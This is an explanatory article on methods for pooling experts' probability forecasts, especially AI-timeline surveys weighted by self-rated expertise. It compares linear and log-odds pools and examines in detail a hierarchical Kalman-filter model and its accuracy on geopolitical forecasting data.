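# Pooling infrequent forecasts from AI experts by self-rated expertise: what the methods can and cannot deliver

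## What does it mean to pool expert probabilities?

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities for the same event into one probability, or into one distribution if the question is about a date or a quantity. Forecasters in economics, energy and epidemiology do it routinely. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a large survey of AI researchers run in 2016, 2022 and 2023, pooled their opinions about when machines will be able to do all human work.

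Suppose a few hundred AI researchers and AI safety specialists each state a probability that some event will happen by 2040, and rate their own expertise on the question from 1 to 5. They answer on scattered dates over two years, and most never revise their answers. What single number, if any, should a reader take from these answers?

Two projects together show most of these features. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel survey, which asks the same 339 experts about AI every month. Outside AI, *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) uses forecasts of 166 international events by 2,365 people, who rated their own expertise on each question. The median forecaster gave one forecast per question. The paper pools the forecasts with a hierarchical statistical model. Whether that model would suit AI experts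 depends partly on what the pooled number is for.

### Forecasts and how to score them

A probability forecast is a number between 0% and 100% for a statement that will turn out true or false, such as a 20% chance that a given law passes this year. Odds express the same forecast as p/(1−p), where p is the probability, so 20% becomes 0.25, or 1 to 4. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is −1.39 for 20%, zero for 50%, and +1.39 for 80%.

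Log-odds have no upper or lower limit. A forecast of 1% has log-odds of −4.6, one of 0.1% has −6.9 and one of 0.01% has −9.2, so each tenfold cut in a small probability lowers the log-odds by about 2.3. On the ordinary probability scale, the step from 1% to 0.1% is less than one percentage point. Much of the disagreement about how to pool forecasts is about which scale is more useful for describing that step.

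A forecasting question resolves when its outcome is known and the forecasts can be scored. One question in the data from Satopää and colleagues was whether Japan's Nikkei 225 share index would finish at or above 9,500 on 30 September 2011. It finished at around 8,700, so the question resolved that day as a "no". Long-range AI questions may stay open for decades.

The usual score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Because the difference is squared, forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. A person who believes 70% and says 70% expects a score of 0.21, while the same person saying 100% expects 0.30. Not every plausible scoring scheme has this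 property. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of paying a weather forecaster the probability she assigned to the weather that occurred. If she believes 70% sun, 20% cloud and 10% rain, she earns 0.54 on average by reporting those beliefs and 0.70 by claiming that sun is certain.

The Brier score barely distinguishes between extreme probabilities. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, they score 0.980 and 0.998. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, separates them much more clearly, at −4.6 and −6.9.

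A calibrated forecaster's probabilities match how often events happen, so about 60% of the events they put at 60% occur. Calibration alone is of little use because it can be achieved by always forecasting the base rate. In an example from Satopää and colleagues, it rains on 45% of days, so anyone can be perfectly calibrated by saying 45% every morning. Forecasts also need sharpness, which is their distance from the base rate. A forecaster who says 90% on some days and 5% on others is sharp, and is useful too if it rains about that often on those days. Statisticians therefore aim for as much sharpness as calibration allows, a goal that *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) adopts for pooled forecasts as well as individual ones. The sharpness of AI forecasts can be measured from the forecasts and a base rate, but calibration can't yet be checked on most long-range AI questions because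 their outcomes aren't known.

### Three basic pools

Suppose n people have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and their weights w₁ to wₙ are never negative and add up to 1. If the weights are equal, each is 1/n.

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean:

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The log-odds pool takes the mean on the log-odds scale and then converts back:

L = w₁ ln(p₁/(1−p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ/(1−pₙ))

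pooled probability = 1/(1 + e^(−L))

Averaging log-odds with equal weights is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, and the method often goes by that name. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, or the point halfway between the two middle answers when there is an even number of them.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, uses a small example to separate the first two. One person says 1% and another 10%. The linear pool is 5.5%. The log-odds are −4.60 and −2.20, their mean is −3.40, and that converts back to about 3.2%. Now let the first person say 0.1% instead. The linear pool barely moves, to 5.05%, whereas the log-odds pool falls by two thirds, to about 1.0%. A third forecast is enough to bring out how the median behaves:

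| Forecasts | Linear pool | Log-odds pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 5.5% |
| 0.1%, 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% | 5.05% |
| 1%, 10%, 20% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 10% |
| 0.1%, 10%, 20% | 10.0% | 2.9% | 10% |
| 20%, 60%, 70% | 50% | 49% | 60% |

The choice between linear and log-odds pooling matters mainly when someone gives a very small or very large probability, because the two methods nearly agree in the middle of the scale. The median ignores how extreme the outlying answers are, which makes it robust but also discards information.

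Neyman uses Bayes' rule to defend the log-odds pool, which gives 3.2% here, over the linear pool, which gives 5.5%. On the log-odds scale, a person's belief after seeing some evidence equals their starting belief plus a term for the strength of that evidence. If everyone started with the same belief, averaging their log-odds gives the belief of an imaginary person who saw evidence of average strength. In his example, a monster is under one of three beds. One person looks under the first bed, another looks under the second, and neither finds anything. Each now gives the bed they checked 0.04% and splits the rest evenly between the other two. The linear pool gives the third bed only 49.98%, although together the two people have all but ruled out the other beds. The log-odds pool gives it 94.6%. Neyman adds that the log-odds pool has typically beaten the linear one on real forecasting data.

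(Why average the evidence, though, and not add it up? If two people hold separate pieces of evidence pointing the same way, the right answer lies beyond either forecast. Sharpening, which moves a pooled probability away from 50%, is the usual correction.)

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues the opposite, using the same 1% and 10%. Suppose one of the two experts has taken everything into account, the other adds nothing, and you have no idea which is which. Then the right number is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, so the answer is 5.5%. The essay also points out that pooling log odds can give incoherent probabilities. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must occur, and each of three experts gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. Pooling the log odds for each outcome separately gives each one about 32.5%, and the total is about 97% instead of 100%. You can rescale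 the three numbers to a third each, but then the pooled probability of the first outcome depends on whether anybody asked about the other two.

A further, more practical objection is that log-odds have no lower bound, so one careless answer can pull the log-odds pool arbitrarily low, and a single answer of exactly 0% makes it zero. AI surveys contain plenty of such answers. When the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked some of its respondents for the chance that, within ten years, machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, the median reply was 0%. To apply the log-odds pool to that survey, Adamczewski first had to replace the most extreme values with milder ones, and the result depended heavily on his choice of cut-off.

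The choice between the linear pool and the log-odds pool depends on why an expert gave an extreme forecast. If an expert who said 0.1% had investigated the question, the linear pool wastes what they found. If they typed a small number because the question seemed silly, the log-odds pool gives that careless answer enormous influence. Readers can't tell from the forecasts alone which of these happened.

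Most applications still focus on the linear pool, according to a 2019 review cited in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026). *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of fifty years of the field, explains a known defect of this method. The pool becomes less sharp as the individual forecasts differ more, and it can be underconfident even when each forecast is well calibrated. The same loss of sharpness helps when the individual forecasts are overconfident.

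### Weights, and what "hierarchical" means

The last row of the table is an example from *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024), in which three epidemiologists give probabilities of 20%, 60% and 70% that polio will be eradicated by 2030. The third does not work directly on polio. Cutting her weight from 1/3 to 1/5, and raising the other two to 2/5 each, lowers the linear pool from 50% to 46%.

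The best-known scheme for weighting experts, which Roger Cooke developed around 1990, compares each expert's past probability distributions with what was actually observed. It gives more weight to experts whose distributions match well and can give poor performers zero weight. Yet forecasters have long struggled to beat equal weights. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this "forecast combination puzzle" to error in estimating the weights, and they recommend the simple average, among other options, when the historical record is short. Long-range AI questions have almost no record, so unequal weights would have to be based on something other than past accuracy. Self-rated expertise is an obvious candidate because it requires only one extra survey question.

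Self-ratings can also help to estimate a bias that a group of forecasters shares. Suppose that people who call themselves novices habitually stay too close to 50%. One forecast from one novice is not enough to measure that habit, but one forecast from each of several hundred novices is, provided that they share it. In a hierarchical model, some parameters belong to a single question, while others are common to a group of people or to all the questions, and every forecast helps to estimate the common ones. Statisticians call this "borrowing strength". Satopää and colleagues assigned one bias term to everybody with the same self-rating and kept it fixed across all 166 questions. They had little choice, since only 2.1% of the self-ratings were at the top level and some questions had very few such people. Their model therefore assumes that people with the same rating err in the same way, whether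 the question concerns a bailout fund or a share index.

*Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* contrasts the linear pool, which averages the experts' probabilities, with "supra-Bayesian" procedures, in which a decision maker treats the experts' opinions as data and combines them with their own prior belief. The hierarchical model is closer to the supra-Bayesian approach because it treats individual forecasts as noisy readings of a hidden crowd belief. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the literature and found no consensus on an optimal method.

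### Describing, predicting and tracking

That lack of consensus exists partly because people pool probabilities for different purposes. Genest and Zidek organised their 1986 review, *Combining Probability Distributions*, mainly around forming a consensus belief and making use of experts, and treated group decisions as a related matter. For AI forecasts, it helps to separate three purposes: describing what experts think, predicting the event, and tracking change.

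A description of expert opinion succeeds if it reports that opinion faithfully, even if every expert later proves wrong. It should show how much the experts disagree as well as give a central estimate. In Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 survey, the median respondent gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, but the middle half of respondents range from 1% to 60%. He advises against reducing the survey to the single year at which the chance reaches 50%. With a spread that wide, his advice seems right whichever pooling method is used.

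A pooled forecast meant as a prediction is judged by its score when the question resolves, so it can combine opinions in ways that would describe them badly. Elkin and Pettigrew consider an intelligence agency whose head has read every report while each officer has read only some. If they all started from the same beliefs, the best forecast is the head's, and the officers' answers can be ignored, though the result would be a very poor summary of opinion inside the agency. They also discuss a doctor who is 97% sure of a dose and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% sure. The second opinion ought to raise the first doctor's confidence, so a good pooled forecast may be above 97%, higher than either doctor's own estimate.

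Tracking change depends less on getting the level of the pooled forecast right than on using the same question, the same pooling method and preferably the same people each time. If different people answer, a shift may only reflect who they are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares two forecasts that members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel made nine months apart. They forecast how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. In total, 264 experts and superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Of the participants, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15% went up by more than that and 11% went down by more than that.

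That comparison works because everyone in it answered again. When updates are scattered and voluntary, a change in the pool is harder to interpret. Suppose a hundred people put an event at 10%, and then news arrives that would persuade all of them to say 20%, but only twenty come back to revise. The linear pool moves to 12% and the median stays at 10%, because both still count eighty stale forecasts. Counting only the twenty fresh forecasts gives 20%, which is what all hundred would now say. In a real survey, though, those twenty may have come back because they had changed their minds, while the other eighty saw the same news and still thought 10% was right.

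## How does the model built for international events pool rare updates?

Eighty of the hundred forecasts in the last example were stale. Satopää and colleagues deal with stale forecasts by treating each forecast as a noisy reading of the crowd belief on the day someone made it. A September forecast is evidence about the crowd belief in September, and it loses value by November to the extent that the crowd belief has probably moved since. The model estimates that movement from the forecasts other people made in between, so it doesn't need any particular person to update their forecast as long as enough people keep contributing new ones.

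### Few forecasts per person, many per question

The data come from a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency serving US intelligence, in which five university-based groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for world events (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). The University of Pennsylvania's group recruited its forecasters through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. These forecasters needed at least a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests.

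The model's 166 questions were about events between 29 September 2011 and 8 May 2013. Forecasters rated their own expertise from 1 ("not at all expert") to 5 ("extremely expert"), and 56% of the ratings were a 1 or a 2, although the paper calls all the forecasters experts. They could revise their forecasts whenever they liked. They earned $150 for taking part often enough, regardless of accuracy, and a leaderboard displayed the 20 best Brier scores.

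| | Lowest | Median | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days a question stayed open | 4 | 72 | 106 | 418 |
| People forecasting on a question | 212 | 694 | 784 | 1,690 |
| Forecasts per person on a question | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 131 |
| Questions answered per person | 1 | 36 | 55 | 166 |

The average person on an open question made 0.017 forecasts a day, or one every two months, which is too few to track how one person's opinion changes. But an average question had 784 people, who together made about 13.5 forecasts a day. The method relies on having many forecasts per question at least as much as it copes with having few per person.

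Some days have far fewer forecasts than the average suggests. Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012), in *The Good Judgment Project*, used forecasts from the same tournament and warned against pooling only the current day's forecasts, because too few people may have forecast that day. They kept older forecasts but gave them less weight as they aged. A decay time of a couple of days worked best in most of their tests. The hierarchical model also discounts old forecasts, but it estimates the discount rate separately for each question.

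### The two equations

One equation connects the forecasts to the crowd belief, and another connects each day's crowd belief to that of the day before:

log-odds of a forecast = bias factor × crowd belief + noise

crowd belief today = γ × crowd belief yesterday + shock

In symbols, for person i with self-rating j on day t of a question:

Yᵢₜ = bⱼXₜ + vᵢₜ, with vᵢₜ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²

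Xₜ = γXₜ₋₁ + wₜ, with wₜ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ²

The crowd belief X is itself in log-odds, so 0 stands for 50%.

| Symbol | Meaning | How widely it applies |
|---|---|---|
| b | Bias factor | Everybody with the same self-rating, on all 166 questions |
| σ² | Variance of the noise, or how much forecasters disagree | All people and all days on one question |
| γ | Drift of the crowd belief | All days on one question |
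| τ² | Variance of the daily shocks | All days on one question |
| X | Crowd belief | One day on one question |

The bias factors are therefore the only parameters the questions share. Suppose the crowd belief is 80%, which is 1.39 in log-odds. A group with a bias factor of 0.5 will give forecasts centred on 0.69, or 67%. If the crowd belief is 20%, the same group's forecasts will centre on 33%, and if it is 50%, the factor makes no difference. A group with a factor above 1 is overconfident, and its forecasts move away from 50% in the same symmetrical way. A bias factor can therefore describe only too much or too little confidence. The model has no term for other habits, such as overrating the chance of war on every question, which some people may do and which would push their log-odds in one direction on both sides of 50%.

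The model treats any other departure from the crowd belief as noise, whether it comes from a passing mood or a false belief. Satopää and colleagues estimated a noise variance of 2.43 for a question on whether all 17 eurozone countries would ratify an expansion of the European bailout fund before 1 November 2011, and 1.77 for the Nikkei question. If a group's forecasts centred on 50%, about two thirds of them would lie between 17% and 83% on the bailout question and between 21% and 79% on the Nikkei question, so a single forecast is a very poor estimate of the crowd belief.

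The daily shocks represent changes in the world that alter the chance of the event. Their estimated variance was 0.269 for the bailout and 0.039 for the Nikkei, so a typical day's shock would move a crowd belief of 50% to 63% (or 37%) for the bailout and to 55% (or 45%) for the Nikkei. According to the paper, the bailout shocks were larger because ratification depended on several conditions that could change overnight, whereas the share index was fairly steady.

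The remaining parameter, γ, multiplies the crowd's log-odds each day. If γ is 1.02, a crowd belief of 62% grows to 73% in 35 days without any shocks, because the log-odds double from 0.5 to 1.0. If γ is below 1, the belief moves back towards 50%. Satopää and colleagues expected values above 1 on every question, because each had a closing date by which the uncertainty would be gone. There is much less reason to expect a noticeable daily drift on a question that will stay open for decades.

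(A predictable drift may look irrational, since people who know that their belief is going to rise ought to raise it now. On the log-odds scale there is no contradiction. Say that the crowd belief is 80% today and will be either 70% or 90% tomorrow, with equal chances. The expected probability is still 80%, but the expected log-odds rise from 1.39 to 1.52.)

Before the first forecast arrives, the model gives X a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which implies a 95% probability that the crowd belief lies between 12% and 88%. An ordinary day's forecasts are enough to outweigh this starting point. The priors on the other parameters are meant to carry almost no information. For an event with more than two outcomes, the model needs a crowd belief for each outcome except one, which serves as the base case.

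### What a self-rating does to a forecast

Self-ratings enter the model only through the bias factors. To see how, suppose that the factors are already known, and take one day's forecasts without any prior information. The most likely crowd belief is the value of X that makes the sum of the squared noise terms as small as possible:

X = (b₁Y₁ + b₂Y₂ + … + bₙYₙ) / (b₁² + b₂² + … + bₙ²)

Here b₁ is the bias factor of the first person's group, and so on. Two people both say 73%, which is 1.0 in log-odds. One rated herself a 2 and belongs to a group with a factor of 0.5, while the other chose a 4 and has a factor of 0.8. Then

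X = (0.5 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 1.0) / (0.25 + 0.64) = 1.3 / 0.89 = 1.46

which is 81%. The pooled probability is higher than either forecast because both people belong to underconfident groups.

The model first divides each forecast's log-odds by the bias factor, which turns 1.0 into 2.0 (88%) for the first person and into 1.25 (78%) for the second. It then averages the two results, with weights proportional to the squares of the factors (28% and 72%). The first person gets less weight because dividing by 0.5 doubles the noise in her forecast as well as the signal. A group whose forecasts were unrelated to the crowd belief would have a factor close to zero and get almost no weight.

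A forecaster with a higher self-rating thus gets more weight only if the group with that rating turns out to have a larger bias factor. The model has no separate measure of a group's reliability, because the noise variance is the same for all five ratings. Suppose two groups both have a bias factor of 1, but one is erratic, with four times the noise variance of the other. A forecaster from the steady group gives log-odds of 1.0, and one from the erratic group gives 3.0. The model averages them to 2.0, or 88%. With a separate variance for each group, it would weight them 4 to 1 and produce 1.4, or 80%.

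Nothing in the equations requires the factors to rise with expertise, either. The fitting procedure could have found self-described experts to be the most timid group of all. (In the tournament data every group came out underconfident, and those who gave themselves a 5 were the least so.)

People rated themselves separately on each question, so the same person could have one bias factor on a question about Greek debt and another on a question about Sudan. Satopää and colleagues sketch an extension in which each person has an individual factor that varies around the group's. They didn't fit it because most people had given only one forecast per question and it was unclear how to check the individual estimates.

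### Days with few forecasts, or none

The crowd belief changes over time and cannot be observed directly. The hierarchical model tracks it with a Kalman filter, the usual method for this kind of problem. A ship's navigation computer, for example, uses the filter to predict the ship's position from its last known position and speed, then corrects the prediction whenever a satellite reading comes in.

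The filter carries two numbers from day to day, an estimate x of the crowd belief and a variance P for the error in that estimate. A textbook chapter, *The Kalman Filter*, sets out the one-dimensional version. Each day begins with a prediction:

predicted x = γ × yesterday's x

predicted P = γ² × yesterday's P + τ²

If a forecast with log-odds y then arrives, the filter updates the prediction:

K = predicted P / (predicted P + σ²)

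new x = predicted x + K × (y − predicted x)

new P = (1 − K) × predicted P

The gain K, which lies between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap between prediction and forecast that the update closes. These formulas assume a bias factor of 1. For any other factor b, y becomes y/b and σ² becomes σ²/b². When several people with the same rating make forecasts on the same day, the filter can use the mean of their log-odds and divide the noise variance by the number of people.

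On a day without forecasts, the filter skips the update step and carries the prediction and its variance forward, as *Missing Data*, from the same textbook, explains. Standard time-series methods are designed for data with a value at every, or nearly every, time point, so this rule is a large part of why the model works on such irregular data.

Suppose yesterday's estimate was 1.00 (73%) with a variance of 0.10, and let γ be 1.02, τ² 0.04 and σ² 2. The prediction for today is 1.02 with a variance of 0.144. What happens next depends on how many people forecast:

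| Forecasts today | Gain | New estimate | New variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.02 (73%) | 0.144 |
| One, at 50% | 0.07 | 0.95 (72%) | 0.134 |
| Thirteen, with mean log-odds of 0 (50%) | 0.48 | 0.53 (63%) | 0.074 |

A single dissenter barely moves the estimate, while thirteen pull it about halfway to their own view. If nobody forecasts for ten days, the estimate drifts up to 1.22 (77%) and the variance rises to 0.63. If one person then forecasts, the gain is 0.24, more than three times what it was before. The model therefore gives a new forecast more weight after a longer gap.

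The published variances allow a rough estimate of how long a forecast kept its influence in the real data. If we assume the average rate of 13.5 forecasts a day, ignore drift and set the bias factors to 1, the gain settles at about 0.4 on the Nikkei question and 0.7 on the bailout question. Lower bias factors would reduce both gains, but a forecast would still lose most of its influence within a few days. This agrees well with the decay time that Ungar and colleagues found by trial and error. The crowd belief on a given Friday is therefore largely an average of what different people said that week.

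In practice γ, σ², τ² and the bias factors are also unknown. Satopää and colleagues estimate everything together by Gibbs sampling, which alternates between two kinds of random draw. Starting with a set of trial parameters, the program runs the filter forwards through the days, then works backwards to draw a plausible path for the crowd belief. It then draws new parameters given that path, and repeats both steps for thousands of rounds. The estimate is the average over the rounds.

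Because of the backward pass, the estimate for day 40 also uses forecasts from day 45. That is sensible for reconstructing history, but it means refitting the model whenever a new forecast arrives. Satopää and colleagues list this as a limitation for fast streams of forecasts. Refitting would hardly be a problem for a monthly survey. A thousand draws for 50 questions, each with 100 days and 50 people, took them 215 seconds on an ordinary processor of the time.

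The same equations can predict where the crowd belief will be h days from now. Repeating the prediction step without any updates gives

X after h days = γ^h × X today + γ^(h−1) × (first shock) + … + γ × (second-to-last shock) + (last shock)

Multiplying a random quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ², so the shocks contribute a total variance of

τ² × (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … + γ^(2h−2))

Satopää and colleagues printed the sum in the formula as 1 + γ + γ² and so on, but each term should be squared, giving 1 + γ² + γ⁴ and so on. For γ = 1.02 and 30 days, the printed sum is 40.6 and the correct one is 56.5, so anyone using the printed formula would be too sure of the prediction. The error doesn't affect the paper's results, which concern only the current crowd belief.

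### Why forecasts alone can't fix the scale

So far the bias factors have been treated as something that the forecasts can reveal. They can reveal only part of it. In the first equation the bias factor and the crowd belief appear as a product, so if you halve every bias factor and double every crowd belief, the expected forecasts stay exactly the same. (The shock variance has to be four times as large to match.) Here are three versions of one day on one question:

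| Bias factor, rating 3 | Bias factor, rating 5 | Crowd belief | Expected forecast, rating 3 | Expected forecast, rating 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.30 | 0.8 (69%) | 69% | 74% |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.0 (73%) | 69% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.6 (83%) | 69% | 74% |

The forecasts show that people with a rating of 5 are 1.3 times as confident as people with a rating of 3. But no number of forecasts can show whether the crowd belief is 69% or 83%, because telling whether the whole crowd is timid requires knowing how often it was right.

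Satopää and colleagues solve the problem with a two-step procedure called Sample-And-Calibrate. In the sampling step, they set the factor for rating 3 to 1, which means choosing the top row of the table for convenience, and run the Gibbs sampler. In the calibration step, they divide every crowd belief by a single number β, multiply every bias factor by β and divide every shock variance by β², leaving σ² and γ unchanged. They choose the β that gives the rescaled crowd beliefs the best total score, Brier or logarithmic, on questions whose outcomes are known.

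Suppose the sampling step puts the crowd belief at log-odds of 0.8, or 69%, on each of ten questions, and eight of the ten events happened. Both scores are best at a probability of 80%, which has log-odds of 1.39, so β is 0.8/1.39, or 0.58. The bias factor falls from 1 to 0.58 for rating 3 and from 1.3 to 0.75 for rating 5. A β below 1 moves every estimate further from 50%.

One resolved question is not enough to fit β. If the event happened and the crowd belief was above 50%, lowering β always improves the score, so the search keeps lowering it and pushes the probability towards 100%. The procedure needs many questions, including some on which the crowd leaned the wrong way, and the tournament supplied 166. The total score adds up about 17,500 daily estimates, but all the estimates for one question share the same outcome, and a question that stayed open for 418 days counts about a hundred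 times as much as one that closed after four.

β can push an estimate away from 50% or pull it closer, but can't move it to the other side. If heavy noise has left the crowd belief at 45% when it should be 55%, sharpening makes the error worse. For this reason the paper recommends that the sampling step fix the bias factor of whichever group is likely to have the largest one, since a very underconfident group's forecasts lie close to 50% and noise easily carries them across.

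Satopää and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial data in which they knew the true crowd belief. With the logarithmic score, the estimated probabilities were off by about 3 percentage points on average, and the bias factors by 0.17. A simple moving average did almost as well on the probabilities, but it can't estimate bias factors. The test conditions favored the procedure, because all 50 simulated people forecast every day and the simulation generated their forecasts from the model's own first equation. The results show that the procedure can recover the right answer when its assumptions hold and data are plentiful, but the test didn't cover rare updates.

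In the real data, all 166 questions had at least one forecast of 0% and at least one of 100%, and the log-odds of both are infinite. Satopää and colleagues changed these forecasts to 1% and 99%, and report that other reasonable values gave similar results. People gave their probabilities to two decimal places, so after this change no forecast below 1% entered the model.

They also reversed some questions so that 83 events had happened and 83 had not. Reversing a question turned "will it happen?" into "will it fail to happen?" and a forecast of 30% into 70%. This makes the base rate 50%, so sharpness is easy to judge. It should not change the model's own fit, because reversing a question only changes the sign of all its log-odds, and both equations still hold with the signs changed.

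### What the model takes for granted

The equations treat the noise in each forecast as independent of the noise in the others. That assumption is doubtful even for the tournament. Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to work alone, while others could see how the crowd's forecasts were distributed, traded in a prediction market or worked in teams that shared articles and arguments. People who read the same article are likely to make the same mistake. If the noise variance is 2 and any two people's noise has a correlation of 0.1, the mean of 100 forecasts has a standard error of 0.47 in log-odds, compared with 0.14 under independence. With that correlation, adding more people can't bring the standard error below 0.45.

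The model also treats repeated forecasts by one person as independent. One person made 131 forecasts on a single question, the most of anyone, and these count the same as single forecasts from 131 people with the same rating. In the second year of the tournament, superforecasters averaged 7.8 forecasts per question, while people working alone averaged 1.4, so the most engaged people had several times the influence of the rest.

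A deeper objection is to the model's assumption of a single crowd belief, a hidden probability that every forecaster observes with independent noise. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) find this hard to believe, though two of the three had helped to build the hierarchical model. They think people disagree mainly because they have, or use, different information. The right amount of sharpening then depends on how much their information overlaps. If two people read the same report and both say 73%, the pooled forecast should be 73%. If they both started at 50% and reached 73% on entirely separate evidence, their log-odds add up to 2.0, so the pooled forecast should be 88%.

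The hierarchical model applies the same bias factors to every question, so it can't distinguish these cases. Its calibration step does link forecasts to outcomes, which addresses another of the paper's criticisms, that averages of forecasts lack such a link. But the calibration reflects the typical overlap across 166 questions, so the model will probably sharpen too much on a question where everybody relies on the same few sources.

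Both the noise and the shocks follow normal distributions, which Satopää and colleagues call a strong assumption. Shocks in world politics can be far larger than a normal distribution allows. One tournament question asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at around 20% and slowly lowered their forecasts. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. A move in the crowd belief from, say, 10% to 99% in a day requires a shock of 6.8 in log-odds. That is 13 times the standard deviation of the shocks in the bailout question and 34 times that in the Nikkei question. The model can accommodate such a day only by raising τ² for the whole question, which makes the crowd belief look volatile on quiet days too.

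The model also assumes that the bias factors stay the same across subjects and over the life of a question. There is some evidence against constancy over time. Mellers and colleagues found that about 70% of forecasts of 100% were correct when people made them in the first fifth of a question's life, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. The hierarchical model treats these early and late forecasts the same way, apart from what it learns from other people's forecasts on those days. It also keeps the noise variance constant, although Satopää and colleagues expect disagreement to shrink as the closing date approaches and suggest letting the variance change.

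Who forecasts matters just as much, and people in the tournament chose which questions to answer and when. The model can adjust if more self-rated novices forecast on Tuesday than on Monday, because it uses their ratings, but it treats people with the same rating as interchangeable. Like the simpler pools, it gives a misleading estimate if only the people who changed their minds after a news event submit forecasts. Satopää and colleagues say that predicting the future crowd belief requires a representative stream of forecasters. Today's estimate requires one too, because it depends so much on who forecast in the past few days.

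The calibration step requires resolved questions, and it works only if forecasters are as underconfident on new questions as they were on the resolved ones. Without outcomes, the procedure stops after the sampling step. Its results still show which groups are more confident than others and whether the crowd belief has moved towards or away from 50%, but they give no basis for choosing between 69% and 83%.

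## How much accuracy did the model gain, and did expertise ratings supply it?

Satopää and colleagues divided 166 resolved questions into ten sets of 16 or 17. They fitted their model to nine sets and scored it on the tenth, repeating this until every set had served as the test. For each test question, they calculated a new probability every day from day 2 onward by pooling all the forecasts made up to and including that day. They gave each daily probability its own Brier score, which produced 17,475 scores for each method they tried.

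This procedure, called ten-fold cross-validation, keeps a test question's outcome out of the fitting. But the training sets usually included questions that closed after the test question did. Anyone running the model live would have had fewer outcomes to calibrate on, especially in the first months.

### The scores

The most informative baseline for the hierarchical model is the same Kalman filter with every bias factor set to 1 and no calibration step. This plain filter only smooths the forecasts, without using self-ratings or past outcomes.

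The other three comparison methods are moving averages, which do learn from past outcomes. Each day they mix a pool of that day's forecasts with their own result from the previous day, in the proportion that scored best on the training questions. The simplest averages the probabilities within each self-rating group, then takes a weighted mean of the five averages, using the weights that scored best in training. The second passes that weighted mean through a flexible curve (the cumulative beta distribution), which can push it away from 50%. The third works in log-odds and multiplies each person's log-odds by a number that depends on their self-rating, so it can also push the forecast away from 50%.

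Satopää and colleagues also ran their own model in three versions. Two differ only in whether they calibrate with the logarithmic or the Brier score. The third, the "fully Bayesian" version, estimates the crowd belief and the scaling number β together instead of one after the other.

| Method | Uses self-ratings | Can sharpen | Score by day | Score by question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical model, logarithmic calibration | Yes | Yes | 0.096 | 0.082 |
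| Hierarchical model, Brier calibration | Yes | Yes | 0.096 | 0.083 |
| Hierarchical model, fully Bayesian | Yes | Yes | 0.097 | 0.083 |
| Plain filter | No | No | 0.100 | 0.089 |
| Moving average of log-odds | Yes | Yes | 0.102 | 0.090 |
| Moving average with beta curve | Yes | Yes | 0.104 | 0.091 |
| Moving average | Yes | No | 0.111 | 0.102 |

The score by day counts every daily score equally, so questions that stay open for many days dominate it. The score by question averages the daily scores within each question first and then averages across questions.

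Someone who said 50% every day would score 0.25, and every method in the table does far better. The best version of the model improves on the simple moving average by 14% measured by day and 20% measured by question, but it improves on the plain filter by only 4% and 8%. The plain filter, which doesn't use the expertise ratings, also slightly outperforms all three moving averages that do.

The model's lead over the plain filter varied with how long a question stayed open. On the 36 questions open for 30 days or less, the best version of the model scored 0.055 by question and the plain filter 0.064. On the 32 questions open for between 30 and 60 days, they practically tied, at 0.105 and 0.106. On the 98 questions open for 60 days or more, they scored 0.085 and 0.092. Satopää and colleagues note that the short questions generally involved very little uncertainty. Bold forecasts score well on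 easy questions, and the fully Bayesian version, which turned out to be overconfident, did best on the short ones.

The paper gives a figure in brackets after each score, such as 0.142 after the model's 0.082 and 0.116 after the plain filter's 0.089, and calls it a standard error. These figures describe how much the scores vary from one question to the next, so they don't show directly whether the differences between methods are larger than chance would produce. With 166 questions, a spread of 0.142 gives the model's average score a standard error of about 0.011, which is larger than the 0.007 difference between the model and the plain filter.

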